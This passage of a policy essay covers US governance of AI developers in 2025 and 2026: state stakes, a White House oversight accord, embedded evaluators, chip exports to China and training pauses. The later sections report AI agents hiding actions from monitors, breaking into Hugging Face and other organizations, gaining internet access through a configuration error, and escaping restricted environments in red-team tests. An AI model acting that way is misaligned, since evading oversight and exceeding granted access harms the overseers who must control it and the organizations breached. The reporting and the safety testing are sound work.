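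Large revenues make an arrangement less likely to collapse for lack of money but more attractive to buyers, so they do not settle whether governments would keep control. A ban on such sales helps only until legislators change it.

### The case against state ownership

R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, opposes every form of state ownership in AI, from full nationalization to small shareholdings. Its analysts argue that markets find good ideas by letting many firms try and fail. If the government owned part of some firms, they say, officials would have to choose which ones to support, and firms would put their effort into pleasing politicians. The analysts also expect state ownership to shrink the United States' lead over other countries, which they credit to private investment.

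Their last objection, which is more specific to AI, is that a government with shares in a developer could influence what people read, since they increasingly rely on AI models for information. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, has also warned that nationalization would speed up the merging of corporate and government power.

In a second article, R Street offers three European examples to show that small stakes cause the same trouble:

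- **Deutsche Telekom**, in which the German state kept a large holding after 1996, lobbied to protect its copper network while Germany fell behind in broadband.
- **Airbus** ran more than two years late with its A380 airliner, and French and German leaders then bargained over which country's workers would lose their jobs.
- **Renault's** board wanted to keep one vote per share. In 2015 the French state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its holding temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, and blocked the plan.

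R Street concludes that state ownership "reliably" produces stagnation, but three cases chosen to illustrate failure can't show that. It concedes that Airbus built competitive aircraft and broke into Boeing's market. A fully private telephone company might also have protected its copper network. The Renault case is stronger, because a state with a fifth of the shares overruled the board.

### The case for public stakes

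Supporters of public stakes disagree about what the stakes are for. Trump has spoken mostly about money, saying in June that the American public could become "a partner". OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of AI-driven growth. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly discussing a 5% stake for the government, and he suggested that other leading developers contribute the same, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested taxes on AI companies or investment accounts for all citizens.

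Sanders wants control as well as money. He told reporters that the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that hurt people. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

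These goals can conflict. A commissioner who delayed a dangerous model would protect public safety but hurt solvency, on which the size of everyone's payment would depend. American Action Forum, another think tank critical of the bill, objects that competitors could end up acting together if one government body sat in every boardroom with the same instructions. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the critics doubt that anyone could enforce this. People who want all developers to slow down at once might welcome such coordination, so the objection carries weight mainly with those who think competition in AI does more good than harm.

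Both sides agree that shares can bring real power. In 2025 the Trump administration obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel and used it to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. R Street calls this an abuse, while someone who wants the public to be able to block a decision could cite it as proof that the method works. The two sides disagree about whether elected officials would use that power over AI for safety or for their own ends.

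### Where the US government stands

In the Time interview Trump flatly rejected nationalizing the leading laboratories but did not rule out taking shares in them. Asked about OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In November he said he would have loved to take a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, but had worried about the law. Semafor then reported that he was considering it. In June his advisers disagreed over where to hold any shares in AI firms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into accounts for children, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

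The government also directs AI companies without owning them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) calls this "soft nationalization" and describes a likely sequence in which officials first ask for information and tests, then require permission for some releases, and then involve the laboratories in military work. Full state ownership would follow only if these steps failed or a crisis came. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Around the same time, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its Fable 5 model because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards.

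The same article describes China's approach as steering. The government can influence its laboratories through registration rules, procurement and access to computing, so it has little need to own them. A takeover might also drive away the engineers the government depends on.

Privatization is therefore not very fashionable in Washington at present. Under Trump, a Republican, the government has bought stakes in dozens of companies, which the Cato Institute's Tad DeHaven called "one of the most monumental changes in U.S. economic policy". But Trump made these investments without legislation, so a later president could probably sell many of them without it. The government has treated such holdings as temporary before. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury sold its last shares in the insurer AIG in 2012 and in General Motors in 2013.

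Party politics could also lead the government to sell its stakes. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes next year. They wouldn't necessarily sell, since some of them want more public ownership than Trump does. A stake that both parties support for different reasons may last longer than one that only a single president wants.

### The White House accord

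On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), both written by law firms for clients, describe four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor assesses both. A committee of independent directors reads the audits and makes sure the company fixes the problems the auditor finds.

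Each company controls every layer of oversight, including the auditor, which it chooses and pays. Nobody outside the companies can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. So the auditors could start work a month before those standards exist.

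Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a giant loophole in the accord and asked who would audit the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is still a good one. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they inspect. That arrangement failed badly at Enron, so American law puts them under a public oversight board, but the accord provides no such board for AI auditors.

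All this makes the accord easy for the companies to accept, but it is weak evidence of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The accord weakened no existing rule, and the administration had its own reasons for a light approach. According to Ya Libnan's *5 takeaways from Trump’s combative Time interview* (2026), Trump dismissed warnings about AI's danger to humanity as "phony threats" and named the Justice Department and the FBI as his guardrail. Given those beliefs, he would probably have preferred self-policing even if no company had asked for it.

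Not every official has sided with the companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several of them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that firms can use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials Trump created in October to coordinate AI policy and report within 120 days.

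Ferguson's warning is relevant to developers' support for California's laws on AI auditors. A company may back a rule because it thinks the rule is right, because it already complies, or because smaller rivals would find compliance harder. Only the last motive resembles the railroads' bargain that Olney described in 1892, and a company's support alone is not enough to establish its motive.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

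In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Such evaluators see more than visiting inspectors do, but they depend on the company for access and may come to share its outlook.

The defence of this arrangement is that few people outside the laboratories know enough to check them. The best evidence for this is a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research. They found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An official without their skills, or without the access OpenAI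 gave them, would almost certainly have missed it. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

Expertise protects the public only if someone acts on what the experts find. The Atomic Energy Commission had expert advisers, but it kept their doubts about the Detroit reactor from the public. So it matters a great deal whether evaluators embedded in AI companies may publish their findings without the company's consent, and whether the company can dismiss the evaluators.

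Capture could also end an AI arrangement less directly. R Street quotes the economist Alfred Kahn as observing that a commission responsible for an industry comes to confuse the public interest with that of the existing companies. Jimmy Carter put Kahn in charge of the board that regulated American airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board too thoroughly for it to be reformed, and he helped Congress abolish it. The airlines' influence, which had kept the controls in place for decades, became the main argument for ending them.

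### Chip exports

The United States has loosened its controls on AI chips several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American firms and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

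In April 2025 the administration halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier American limits. About three months later it told Nvidia that sales could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese magnets.

A bigger change followed in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's more powerful H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the January rule that put this into effect. Officials would judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold for use in the United States, independent laboratories had to test the chips going to China, and a 25% tariff applied. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said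 that controls should evolve with technology and that the sales would strengthen American technology companies.

From December to May, officials approved licences for nearly 879,000 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied intensely before the December decision, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. New York Times reporters who visited the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

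Of the AI controls so far, the one on chip sales to China comes closest to regulatory capture. Nvidia stood to gain and pushed first, and the policy moved towards what it wanted. Hurried reviews would be hard to defend on national security grounds. But Trump was also bargaining with China over trade, and some people outside the industry sincerely believe that China should depend on American chips. The Treasury's share probably mattered little, since Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October, and a 25% tariff on that would have raised at most about $600 million.

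The loosening did not last. China's government restricted the imports, about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, and by mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping. That month the Commerce Department also tightened the rules, despite the industry's influence over the earlier decision. Chinese companies now need American approval to have advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers such as TSMC, and they can no longer freely use such chips in data centres abroad. The new rules came days after Nvidia's board dismissed Huang over alleged misconduct, while Congress was asking whether the company had evaded controls. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, with strong encouragement from Trump.

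### Pauses and restarts in 2026

Anthropic had promised for years to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Outside competition is the simplest explanation, since a company that stopped alone would lose ground without making the technology safer.

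Five months later both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work anyway. In July a large number of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety.

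| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training its latest models to prepare them for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Training its most capable models, after a new incident | 11 days, until 1 October |

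In the September incident, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Before restarting again, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents escaped in several ways, and the company fixed the flaws they had used, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

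The dates of these pauses are weaker evidence of how long alarm lasts than they seem. OpenAI stopped to make repairs and restarted when it judged them finished, so the 11 days mostly measure how long the repairs took. Competitors kept training in the meantime, which gave OpenAI a reason to hurry.

The public was still worried at the end of the year. Mint's *The high political cost of Trump’s loyalty to Jensen Huang* describes a backlash from voters who fear for their jobs and suspect politicians of favouring insiders. But fear of losing work leads to different measures from fear of agents that escape. It might lead to taxes and public shareholdings while leaving training unrestricted.

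Worry about AI also has no obvious end date, unlike the fear of Germany in 1918 or of the Soviet Union in 1991. It could fade after a few years without a serious incident, and effective controls would make such a period more likely. An AI arrangement could lapse in quiet years and revive after a shock, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did. Rivals might use the lapse to train models that nobody could later recall.

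Fear of China supports keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies, but it also makes restraint at home look dangerous, as R Street's argument about competitiveness shows. If that fear grew, the United States might tighten its export rules while loosening its limits on American laboratories. Military need could also strengthen state control. The Cairo Review lists dependence on AI in warfare among the developments that might lead Washington to take more power over the laboratories. Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon in early 2026 because the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. If the government took over a laboratory to settle such a quarrel, it would probably keep control for as long as the armed forces needed the laboratory, as it has with GPS, but it might not use that control to slow AI development.

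### Voluntary and binding controls

The controls that companies and officials have loosened so far are poor guides to how long a binding arrangement would last. A company's board can rewrite its own pledge, but repealing a law takes a majority in the legislature. A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its competitors, while a law can stop them too. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge would therefore be weaker under a law that covered every serious rival.

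The chip rule of January 2025 never took effect. Its withdrawal shows that a new president may cancel a predecessor's unfinished work, but it is weak evidence of how a government would treat a rule that firms have followed for ten years. The H200 decision changed one part of a system of export controls that began in 2022 and that officials have since tightened. Looking only at the controls that officials loosened would repeat the mistake of studying only the arrangements that ended.

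Binding controls would also meet stronger opposition than voluntary ones. Companies choose voluntary commitments that they can afford, and the six signatories of the accord gave up nothing they were selling. A law that stopped a profitable model would give its owner much more reason to lobby, sue or move abroad. So the record of 2025 and 2026 may understate both how long a binding control could last and how hard firms would fight it.

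A more useful test may come soon. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding. If it did, the law would hold the same six companies to nearly the same promises they had made voluntarily, and observers could compare how well they kept them before and after.
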